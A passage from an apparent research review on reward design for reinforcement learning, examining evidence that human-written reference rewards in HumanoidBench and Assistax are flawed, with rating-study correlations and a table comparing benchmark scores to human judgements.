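The published correlations can't separate the effects of ease of learning, luck and early stopping, because all three could affect every task. Training several policies on each reward without early stopping would remove that factor and show how much performance varies by luck. Repeating this with a stronger learning algorithm would show how much of the remaining difference comes from ease of learning.

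### When the reference reward is wrong

A person wrote the reference reward, so it may not be the sound standard that all these explanations assume it is. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they had designed were suboptimal.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports direct evidence that reference rewards in HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid robot, are flawed. The walking reward combines terms for an upright posture, a forward speed of about 1 m/s and low effort. The crawling reward is similar but requires a low posture inside a tunnel. Of 67 learned policies for the two tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the return that counts as success. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing.

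The learned policies could have been odd solutions that only a learning algorithm would find. To test this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies, so the reference rewards are at fault. A reward that favoured normal walking might be some distance from such a reference because it was better.

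In Assistax, a benchmark for robots that assist patients, a policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

In a small rating study, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips from 22 tasks, and most clips had only one rater. The raters knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. On the clips that both rated, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for whether the robot completed the task but only 0.54 for whether it did so naturally. The naturalness result for HumanoidBench is less doubtful than the 0.54 correlation suggests, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence.

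| Benchmark | Clips | Rank correlation of benchmark score with human completion ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

The distance analysis did not include HumanoidBench or Assistax, so their flawed rewards can't explain the near-zero correlations. On Meta-World, where the score agrees fairly well with human judgement, the reference reward may still be only one of several good ways to reward the task. Measuring the distance between the V1 and V2 rewards, which people wrote for the same tasks, would help check this. If they are also about 0.2 apart, the language model's rewards are as close to the reference as another person's would be.
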